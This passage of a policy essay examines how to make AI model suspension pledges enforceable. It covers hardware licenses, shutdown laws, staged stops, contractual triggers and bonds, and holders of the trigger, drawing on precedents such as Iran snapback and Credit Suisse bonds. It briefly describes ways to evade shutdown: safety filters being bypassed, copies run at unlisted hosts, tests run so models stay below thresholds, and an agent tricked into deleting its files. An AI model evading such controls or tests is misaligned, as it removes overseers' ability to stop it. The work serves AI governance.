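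People would still have to decide about permits under the commitment, because a chip cannot read a laboratory report or detect how someone used a model's answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching for software vulnerabilities, where the same computation can help someone repair a system or attack it.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a baseline ruleset, a list of activities that a chip would still allow after its license expired. It could include small-scale computing and models that authorities had signed as safe. This would limit the power that those who control the licenses have over a chip's owner, but it could defeat a suspension pledge. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips for running finished models might operate without a license because the authorities had approved the popular models. If one of those models later turned out to help people make pathogens,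 nobody could reliably withdraw the approval. Because, as they acknowledge, the full danger of a model may not become clear until long after its release, approval of any model under a suspension pledge should expire.

FlexHEG is not yet a working product, but parts of it exist. The H100 already has keys fused into it at the factory and can prove which software it started with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which existing components engineers could repurpose for the guarantee processor. Ansari says both FlexHEG and embedded off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for chip controls that could halt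 large training runs, but say some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

The closest legislation in the United States, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips and would help prevent smuggling to China. Lawmakers are considering it for the annual defense bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had told him the company could do what the bill requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Location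 reporting would help an inspector find a suspended model's machines, but it would not let anyone shut them down.

Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. The links are some evidence that a state can lock dangerous technology reliably. But they restrain individual officers, not the military as a whole, because the state has the codes. Similarly, locks on AI chips would not restrain a developer that kept the license keys for its own chips.

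### SB 1047 and current law

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. As Perez reports, the bill would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use this power and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

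In specified circumstances, the bill would also have required companies that operate computing clusters, the large groups of connected machines on which models run, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. This would have helped a suspension pledge, since an operator with that capability could act if the developer refused. But the bill's definition of a full shutdown did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so the developer could have completed one while another company kept running the model.

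Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain any binding requirement about stopping. Three of those apply to a system in operation:

- The European Union's AI Act requires people overseeing a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar. A company using such a system must suspend it when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button, although the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the market.
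- A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnam's AI law lets the responsible agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or power supply. American law is even weaker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither authorizes anyone to halt the model involved.

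The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would change this. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end a customer's access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the bill would cover models costing at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. In the earlier bond example, running a suspended model was worth $1 billion a week, or about $143 million a day, so these fines would not deter such a developer without another penalty or direct control. The orders would go to the company operating the model, and the bill does not cover its servers, chips or electricity.

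The lack of legal authority appears to matter in practice. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. The legal share is partly due to counting deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. For autonomous agents, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Companies that deploy agents will therefore need better ways to stop them, as well as someone with the authority to do so.

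### When stopping does harm

Shutting down a system that people rely on can hurt them. If a host switched off the hospital scheduling model early on a Monday, staff might not know which patients were coming or which operating rooms were free. Perez compares the problem to halting a chemical plant. An abrupt stop can cause the leak that operators want to prevent, so plants shut down in a planned order.

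An attacker who gained control of an AI system's off-switch could prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. Industrial safety systems have faced a similar threat. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the security of an off-switch as an open research question, including the possibility that a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other AI systems.

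Renewal lets an attacker cause a needless shutdown without stealing a key. If each permit needs three of five signatures, the attacker could stop the model by keeping three holders offline. An attacker who stole three keys could issue permits and keep a dangerous model running. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends secure hardware for the keys, backups in different places, and different keys for different batches of chips. These measures partly conflict, because each backup protects against destruction but gives a thief another place to look.

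A holder may also misuse its power deliberately. A government that renewed licenses for another country's chips could threaten to stop in order to win a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown and expects many states to find it unacceptable. Requiring several countries to agree would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Stopping in stages could reduce the danger of a sudden shutdown. After the laboratory's report, the host could immediately block questions about biology and refuse new customers. Within a day it could cut off everyone except hospitals, which could use the model only for scheduling. At 72 hours it could shut down the remaining machines. But the early stages depend on the filter that separates biology from scheduling. Fable 5 had such filters, which sent risky requests to a weaker model, and the government justified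 its June order by citing a way to bypass them. If the trigger is evidence that a model's safeguards have failed, a staged shutdown should not rely on the same safeguards.

Notice periods have a similar drawback. A week's warning would help a hospital prepare for the shutdown, but it would also give someone time to finish designing a pathogen, or a developer time to move a copy of the model elsewhere. The host should therefore block transfers of the weights before it announces the shutdown. Long notice makes sense when the danger grows slowly, as with an agent that makes more errors each month.

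Fallback service is the best of the replies because it reduces the harm without keeping the dangerous model running. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water. No AI law in the survey requires this. A pledge could do so by contract, with the developer paying for an older model or a simple booking program in each hospital and testing it twice a year. Such backups also make the pledge more credible, because stopping the model would do less harm.

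Narrow powers can limit abuse. A holder might have authority over one named model, with no access to its weights or its customers' data and no say over the developer's other products. Perez would require emergency orders to state reasons, set conditions for resuming service, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. A company could also ask for prompt review. If the holders do nothing, an expiring order lets the model restart, whereas renewal-based authorization would stop it. Expiry is a reasonable protection against a careless regulator, but a pledge should not let the model restart just because holders missed a meeting. The pledge could require holders to meet before the order expires and extend the order automatically if an attack has cut them off.

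Orders also need reliable proof of who sent them. Perez describes an AI agent that obeyed a stranger who had only copied its owner's display name. The agent handed over its administrator rights, erased its files and switched itself off. The host should check each order with software that the suspended model cannot reach, and the model should have no part in deciding whether the order is valid.

### A second copy or a second host

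A developer can fully obey a shutdown order at one cloud host and keep the model running somewhere else. The host would truthfully report that its machines were off, but the developer might have placed a copy with another cloud company whose contract has no suspension clause, or in its own data center. It might also have licensed the model to a partner that never signed the pledge.

The pledge should cover the model wherever it runs. The developer could agree to use only hosts that have signed the same suspension terms, and to require the same of its subsidiaries, partners and large customers with private copies. Adding a host without those terms would be a breach, even if no trigger had occurred. The outside party could then shut down the listed copies, while the bond would discourage the developer from making unlisted ones. The developer would lose money only if someone found an unlisted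 copy.

Competition between hosts makes this harder. A cloud company that promised never to suspend anyone could attract developers from companies with stricter terms, especially if it operated in a country that did not enforce foreign orders. Hosts would be less likely to lose customers this way if they all adopted the terms together, or if a law bound them all to the same duty, as SB 1047 would have done for some cluster operators in California.

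Voluntary cooperation had some success against the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. But a participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because its members would have quit. The companies fighting Conficker had little reason to protect the worm, whereas a host that shelters a suspended model may be earning billions from it.

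## Automatic contractual triggers

People who hold the keys to a dangerous model may hesitate to use them because the facts are unclear or the developer is pressing them to wait. With an automatic trigger, the parties agree before that pressure begins on a condition, such as a score above a certain level on a named test, and on what must happen if it is met. Someone still has to establish that the condition has been met, but nobody has to decide afresh whether to suspend the model.

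### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has six parts. The examples below again use the pledge to suspend a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

| Part | What the parties must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | The model gives a novice a substantial chance of making a listed pathogen |
| Accepted evidence | What proves it | The model passes two of three named tests |
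| Certifier | Who declares that the evidence is sufficient | An independent laboratory |
| Grace period | How long the developer has to comply | 72 hours |
| Consequence | What follows | The host shuts down the listed machines, and the developer loses part of its bond for each week a copy keeps running |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts | The model stops if no test report arrives by the end of the month |

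The parties want to know whether a model could help novices make a pathogen, but no laboratory will let novices make a real one. Tests have to use a substitute, such as a harmless microbe that is equally hard to grow, and the developer can then argue that success with the substitute proves little. The parties can prevent this argument by agreeing that the test results are decisive, so that the developer must suspend the model if it passes two of the three tests, whatever anyone thinks it could do in practice. Similarly, a single emissions figure triggered the increase in the interest rate on Enel's bonds.

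A grace period gives hospitals time to switch to a backup and the developer time to point out a mistake. But the ban on transferring the weights should start at once.

Drafters can easily overlook what happens when nobody acts. A trigger that requires a laboratory's certificate will never occur if the laboratory loses its funding or spends two years in court. Renewal-based authorization solves this by making the model stop unless its authorization is renewed, but then a hospital's scheduling system can shut down because a laboratory filed its paperwork late.

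### Four kinds of event

| Event | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | It can stop the model before anyone is hurt | The result depends on how hard the testers try |
| Serious incident | Something has really happened | It comes after some of the damage, and its cause may be unclear |
| A rival's suspension or breach | It limits how many customers a careful developer loses | One mistake can affect every developer |
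| Missed report | Anyone can check whether the report arrived | It shows nothing about the danger |

An incident can work as a trigger when the danger starts with minor harm. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company's records can prove the intrusion, and the developer can stop the agent before it does worse. A pathogen might cause a catastrophe on its first use, so the trigger for that danger has to be a test result.

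A rival's conduct can trigger the pledger's duty to suspend its model or end it. The duty may begin when the rival suspends its own model, as in Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably did, and may end if the rival later breaks its promise. The contract needs separate evidence for each trigger, because the rival can announce a suspension publicly but will hide a breach.

A missed report is probably the most useful addition to the other three events. A developer that expects to fail a test has a reason to postpone it, but postponing doesn't help if a missing report stops the model as surely as a bad one. A week's extra notice before the consequence takes effect would deal with most clerical errors.

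### Coordinated pausing and if-then commitments

Two early proposals for AI developers relied on capability tests. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work too.
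4. The developer and outside experts analyze the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

Most of this concerns training and release, but the second step also requires the developer to restrict access to similar models it has already deployed, which amounts to a suspension pledge. Since a developer cannot restrict access to a model whose weights it has published, Alaga and Schuett argue that participants should not publish the weights of their most advanced models.

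They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who does the certifying and enforcing.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
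| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept, though antitrust law could complicate any joint pause. They doubted that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement, and noted that a signatory could still pay the penalty and carry on.

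The scheme sets separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be more demanding. Otherwise a developer could make a small change to a model that had barely failed, rerun the same tests and switch it back on the next day. Alaga and Schuett leave other terms open, including where to set the danger threshold and which models count as "similar". A developer would care a lot about how "similar" was defined if a rival's failure threatened its own product.

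Karnofsky (2024), in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, described a gentler design called an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays development or deployment only if it cannot provide them. In the main example, the capability, or "tripwire," is advising someone without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. A developer with such a model must be able to stop determined users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the weights. If it cannot, it should not deploy or even store the model.

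Karnofsky ranked tests from the most informative to the most practical. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, and compare them with novices without the model. A more practical version would use harmless substitutes. The most practical would ask the model questions about biology, on the theory that a model that answers badly is unlikely to replace an expert. Because the more practical tests are easier than the real task, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting when a model gets close to the tripwire.

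In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that the leading developers should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies resembling if-then commitments, and 16 companies had announced plans for such frameworks. By February 2026 Anthropic's quick biology tests were no longer informative, and its laboratory trial had been slow and ambiguous. A contract that relied only on the quick tests would have stopped models that might have been safe, while one that required the full trial might not have stopped a dangerous model until its successor was already on sale.

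Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's current policy goes further, because all its remaining commitments to delay depend on where competitors stand.

### False alarms and missed events

Suppose a laboratory tests a model every day, and each test has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

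1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31 percent.

Few developers would accept that. In the hospital example, the pledge was worth 50 to the developer after the expected cost of justified stops. If the pledge lasts a year and a needless stop costs 500, the same as a justified one, the developer can accept at most a 10 percent chance of a needless stop. The public would also soon learn to ignore the alarms, because with a one-in-ten chance of a real trigger, roughly three in four alarms would be false.

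The parties could require two of three independent tests to agree. The chance of a false trigger on any one day falls to about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, and the chance over a year falls to about 0.1 percent. If each test misses 10 percent of real events, the group misses an event only when at least two tests miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

Three tests therefore produce fewer false triggers than one and miss fewer real events. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate false triggers but would miss 27 percent of real events.

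These figures depend heavily on the three tests' errors being independent. They may not be, since the laboratories could use the same published questions or all receive a wrongly configured copy of the model. The next table keeps the two-of-three rule and each test's error rates, but assumes that some share of each test's errors comes from a cause that affects all three tests at once.

| Share of errors with a common cause | False trigger within a year | Real events missed |
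|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| One tenth | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| One half | 17% | 5.8% |
| All | 31% | 10% |

A small overlap in the laboratories' errors makes false triggers more than thirty times as likely. If the laboratories shared half their errors, the developer in the hospital example would again refuse to sign. The parties would therefore gain more from using different kinds of evidence than from hiring a fourth laboratory to repeat the same test. They could use, for example, a trial with novices, an expert review and an automated set of questions.

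Errors on different days may also be related. A false alarm caused by chance will probably disappear when the laboratory repeats the test, so a quick retest during the grace period is an easy safeguard. Retesting is less likely to correct a missed event, because testers who do not know how to draw out a model's ability are unlikely to learn how within a day.

Coordinated pausing exposes each developer to the others' false alarms. If five developers each rely on a single daily test and any alarm stops all five, the chance of a needless joint stop within a year is about 84 percent. If each developer's trigger instead requires alarms from two of three independent tests, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Alaga and Schuett also worry that, in a scheme with several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to set off a pause so that it can catch up. The calculations above would not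 apply to such a deliberate false trigger.

### Software-enforced contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds digital money and pays it out under fixed rules. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. A developer could deposit its bond in such a program and set it to recognize the digital signatures of three laboratories. If two of the laboratories signed a report that a suspended model was still running, the program would pay the beneficiary within minutes.

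Having a program hold the money and apply the rules removes the need for a custodian, who might stall, lose its nerve or accept a favor from the developer. Outsiders can also read the rules in advance and confirm that the money is there. The arrangement works best when the trigger is a missed report, because the program can detect without outside information that no signed message arrived before the deadline.

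The program has no direct access to a data center, so it relies on an outside source, called an oracle, to report facts about the world. If two laboratories make the same mistake, or a thief steals two signing keys, the program will pay as promptly as it would for a real violation. Fast payment protects the beneficiary from an obstructive developer, but it also removes the time in which somebody might have noticed the error.

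People can still interfere with a contract that runs automatically on a blockchain. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and took roughly $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to change the shared record and return the money. Companies that issue digital dollars can often freeze them. For a $20 billion bond, software would therefore work well for handling deadlines and signatures, but the parties would still need a court or arbitrator for cases the code did not anticipate.

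### The Iran snapback

The United Nations built a trigger into the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and rigorous inspections, and the UN lifted its sanctions. Restoring sanctions in the usual way would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Resolution 2231 avoided this through a procedure known as snapback:

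1. Any participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is another participant's "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the earlier sanctions return.

Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes this procedure as a reverse veto, because any permanent member could block the resolution needed to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China accepted the arrangement at the time. The Council's vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). No neutral party had to certify a breach. The accusing state's own belief that one had occurred was enough to start the countdown, and the sanctions returned if the Council did nothing.

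On August 28, 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but offered it more time if it would resume talks with the United States, meet its obligations to inspectors and deal with its stockpile of highly enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). No deal followed, and on September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline failed by four votes to nine (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline*, 2025). Western governments consider the sanctions to have returned that weekend.

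Russia, China and Iran deny that they returned at all. Sedehi sets out three objections:

- The Europeans did not negotiate in good faith, since Iran had signed a new agreement with inspectors on September 9.
- They skipped the deal's own process for settling disputes, which would have taken up to 50 days and passed through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board. The Europeans began that process in 2020, but the commission never met.
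- They had broken their own promises to help Iran benefit from sanctions relief, and so could not enforce Iran's.

The second objection is the most useful for drafting a trigger. The resolution mentioned only a notification and 30 days, while the deal annexed to it described the longer process. Britain's ambassador maintained that the procedure required only a notification. But the Europeans had earlier rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its own commitments because Iran had not completed the longer process. One sentence stating whether the longer process had to come first would have removed this objection.

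The dispute has weakened the sanctions. Sedehi explains that the Security Council committee supervising them acts by consensus, so one objection within ten days blocks a decision. Russia and China can therefore stop it from adding names to the sanctions list or addressing violations. The Council never approved any members for the expert panel that was supposed to monitor compliance. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 of the Council's 15 members supported (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia argues that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and left no legal basis for the meeting (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

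Snapback protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but most of the later steps could still be vetoed. Individual governments can still enforce the sanctions, and France has raised the possibility of a separate monitoring team with its allies. An AI pledge could fail in the same way if a model stopped automatically but the developer then had to approve each inspector sent to check that it stayed off. The parties should appoint the inspectors and their replacements when they sign.

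The threat of snapback also did not keep Iran within the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began reducing its commitments about a year later. Iran was already suffering much of the penalty, so it had less to lose from a breach. Similarly, a developer that loses its main customers or its license despite keeping its pledge will have little reason to continue.

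### Credit Suisse's contingent bonds

A contingent bond pays investors a higher return because they may lose their money if the bank that issued it gets into trouble. Credit Suisse had issued contingent bonds called AT1 bonds, whose terms provided for a complete write-off after a "viability event". On March 19, 2023, while the Swiss authorities were arranging for UBS to take over the bank, the financial regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Credit Suisse complied immediately.

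About 3,000 investors and other complainants appealed. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order, and it summarized its reasons in *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). Credit Suisse had enough capital to meet the regulatory requirements, and the government's support provided only cash to cover customers' withdrawals, so the court concluded that the viability event had not occurred. It also found that no statute gave FINMA the necessary power. The government had added a provision authorizing such write-offs to an emergency ordinance on the day of the order, but the court considered that provision unconstitutional.

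FINMA, which had argued that the contract's conditions were met, announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court (FINMA, 2025). The Federal Administrative Court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off, and it put the other bondholders' cases on hold until the Supreme Court rules (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). Bondholders have done worse in the United States, where an appeals court in New York dismissed a case against Switzerland in July 2026 (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

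Recent Swiss rulings on other parts of the rescue have favored the authorities. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, analyze a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers. In October the Supreme Court also upheld the cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse's top managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The lower court had thought that the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them. The Supreme Court found this interpretation too narrow, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). These rulings may help FINMA on the question of legal powers, but less on whether the viability event occurred, which depends on the contract.

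The bond case was still pending on October 22, 2026. The parties had spent more than three and a half years arguing about whether the trigger had occurred for a write-off that took a day. An AI developer could expect a similar dispute over a trigger such as "loss of effective safeguards", and the model would stay switched off or the bond frozen until it was resolved.

AT1 bonds typically also have a numerical trigger, which takes effect if the bank's capital falls below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets. This trigger is much harder to dispute, but it did not take effect at Credit Suisse, where the crisis was a loss of confidence and cash and capital remained above the limit. The broader trigger led to a lawsuit. A suspension pledge could combine the two kinds of trigger. A test score past a set limit would stop the model outright, while a broader finding of danger would stop it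 for only a few weeks unless an arbitrator confirmed the finding.

The Swiss government has since tried to clarify its rules. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) notes that new rules published in October 2025 define FINMA's powers in a viability event and put AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the expert panel

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, once tied important contract terms to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's license would not cover the resulting technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In December 2024 The Information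 reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, which required systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to assess than general intelligence, but a business can become very profitable without AGI.

In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to certain confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Much less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would recognize AGI.

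The companies amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress, so a finding of AGI would no longer end them.

None of this was a promise to suspend a model, but it is a rare case in which leading AI companies made a capability the trigger for large payments. They first let outsiders decide whether the trigger had been met, then removed one of its main consequences. That was reasonable for two companies that wanted a predictable business relationship, and nobody else had a right to object. The people protected by a suspension pledge may not be parties to the contract, so they need a representative who can refuse such a change.

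### Automatic degradation and the case for an override

Patell and Guest propose a harsher trigger for states. If credible evidence showed that the United States had used powerful AI to launch a first strike, some of its key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would automatically lock or degrade. In a simple example, detection of a first strike would cut power to crucial military data centers. The parties would have to agree on how long the punishment lasted and whether it eased over time.

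An enemy might try to set off automatic degradation with faked evidence. Patell and Guest compare this with weapons that unlock only after an attack, where an enemy would instead want to hide the evidence. Blocking a message is often easier than forging one with a valid signature, which favors automatic degradation. But if the mechanism relies on physical sensors, such as radar, faking a convincing signal may be easier than hiding an attack completely. The larger the punishment, the more certain the state would want to be that nobody could fake the trigger.

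The state might also build new systems without the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest that an attempt could trigger the degradation of existing assets, though they regard this as very speculative. A suspension pledge could include a simpler version, in which the developer forfeits part of its bond if an auditor finds that it has deployed a new model outside the agreement.

Patell and Guest cite snapback as a precedent but leave open whether a trigger should have an override like the Council's power to vote for continued relief. An override could let a powerful state escape punishment, but without one, nobody could stop the punishment after a false alarm, which could be disastrous.

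For an AI model the choice is easier, because a suspension is mostly reversible. The host keeps the weights and can restart the model within hours, while a destroyed data center or a canceled bond is much harder to restore. The parties could therefore let the trigger stop the model without exception, then quickly review whether to restart it. The developer should not be able to block or delay the stop, and a restart should need signatures from people who represent the public as well as from the certifier. If the reviewers fail to meet, the model stays off. This would work like snapback but improve on it, because the reviewers would examine the evidence, while the Security Council's members could vote for any reason.

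Permanent consequences need more caution, so the custodian should wait for confirmation before paying out a bond, and nobody should destroy chips because of one laboratory report. Hospitals may need an exception to the immediate stop. The contract should name them at signing, because many customers will probably claim to be essential after the trigger.

### Evading the trigger

A developer can weaken a trigger before anybody signs by insisting on vague words. Even a strict-sounding phrase such as "material uplift to a capable adversary" lets the developer's lawyers dispute what counts as "material", "uplift" and "a capable adversary". The parties can test the draft by giving it to several people who have no stake in the pledge, along with ten invented test reports. If these readers disagree about which reports would require a suspension, the parties should rewrite the trigger.

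A developer can also evade a precisely worded trigger. It might agree to stop a model only if the model passes a test that nobody can afford to run, or name one version of the model and deploy a slightly different one the next month. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who run their own tests can, intentionally or not, run them in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. The contract should cover later versions and let the certifier replace a test that is no longer adequate for newer models. The old test should stay in force until the new one is ready.

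After signing, the developer's easiest way to avoid suspension is to prevent a damaging test result. It could give the laboratory too little time, or a copy of the model that refuses to discuss biology. Karnofsky notes that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompting, further training or better tools. Testers therefore need skill, time and a version without the usual refusals, and they should be able to confirm that it otherwise matches the model customers use. If the developer withholds any of this, the laboratory should record the report as missing, which also triggers the suspension.

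Finally, the developer can dispute the evidence. Some disputes will be justified, since tests do go wrong, and a contract that barred the developer from challenging results would be unfair and perhaps unenforceable. Whether the model runs during the dispute matters most. The developer in the earlier bond example would gain $1 billion for each week that a challenge postponed the suspension, so it would challenge every result. Keeping the model off until a challenge succeeds would instead give the developer a strong reason to produce its best evidence quickly.

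## Who could hold the bond or the trigger

If a model stays off until its developer wins a challenge, whoever declares the trigger can cost that developer $1 billion a week with one signature. The developer will want somebody careful in that position, and the public will want somebody who is actually willing to sign. Any candidate should pass four tests:

- It can see whether the conditions are met.
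- It can act when they are, without the developer's help.
- It gains nothing from acting wrongly, whether by stopping a safe model or by leaving a dangerous one running.
- It can withstand pressure from the developer, investors, customers and governments.

No candidate clearly passes all four tests, but some jobs are less demanding than others. A custodian of cash can wait for an auditor's certificate and needs to see very little. Whoever certifies that a model has met a trigger needs to see almost everything the developer sees.

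| Candidate | What it can see | What it can do | What might bias it | How it stands up to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator | Nearly everything, if it works inside the company | Certify a trigger | Fees, access and future work | Badly, if the developer can dismiss it |
| Cloud host | Which machines are running, but often not which model | Switch them off | Sales, shares in the developer, or a rival product | Well against small customers |
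| Surety or insurer | What its contract lets it inspect | Pay a claim or cancel cover | Its own losses | Fairly well |
| Trustee | The documents it receives | Release money or sign an order | Little beyond its fee | It may ask a court to decide |
| National agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Order a stop, if a law allows it | Politics and national security | Well against a company, less well against its own government |
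| Another state | Little, without inspectors | Seize or switch off what is on its territory | The value of the assets, or of a concession | Badly against a stronger state |
| International body | What its members let inspectors see | Report, and sometimes vote | Its members' interests | A powerful member may block it |

### Paying auditors in Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how much this matters, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm they hired. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. That was less than the cost of taking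 the pollution readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

All 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, entered the experiment. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
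3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

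The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Honest audits therefore changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

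The experiment tested the four changes together, so the effect of random assignment or central payment alone is unknown. It lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked had it run longer. In both groups, around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, although the official punishment was closure. Some had good reasons, such as having changed their products, but the rate is still a reason to make a missed report a trigger in its own right.

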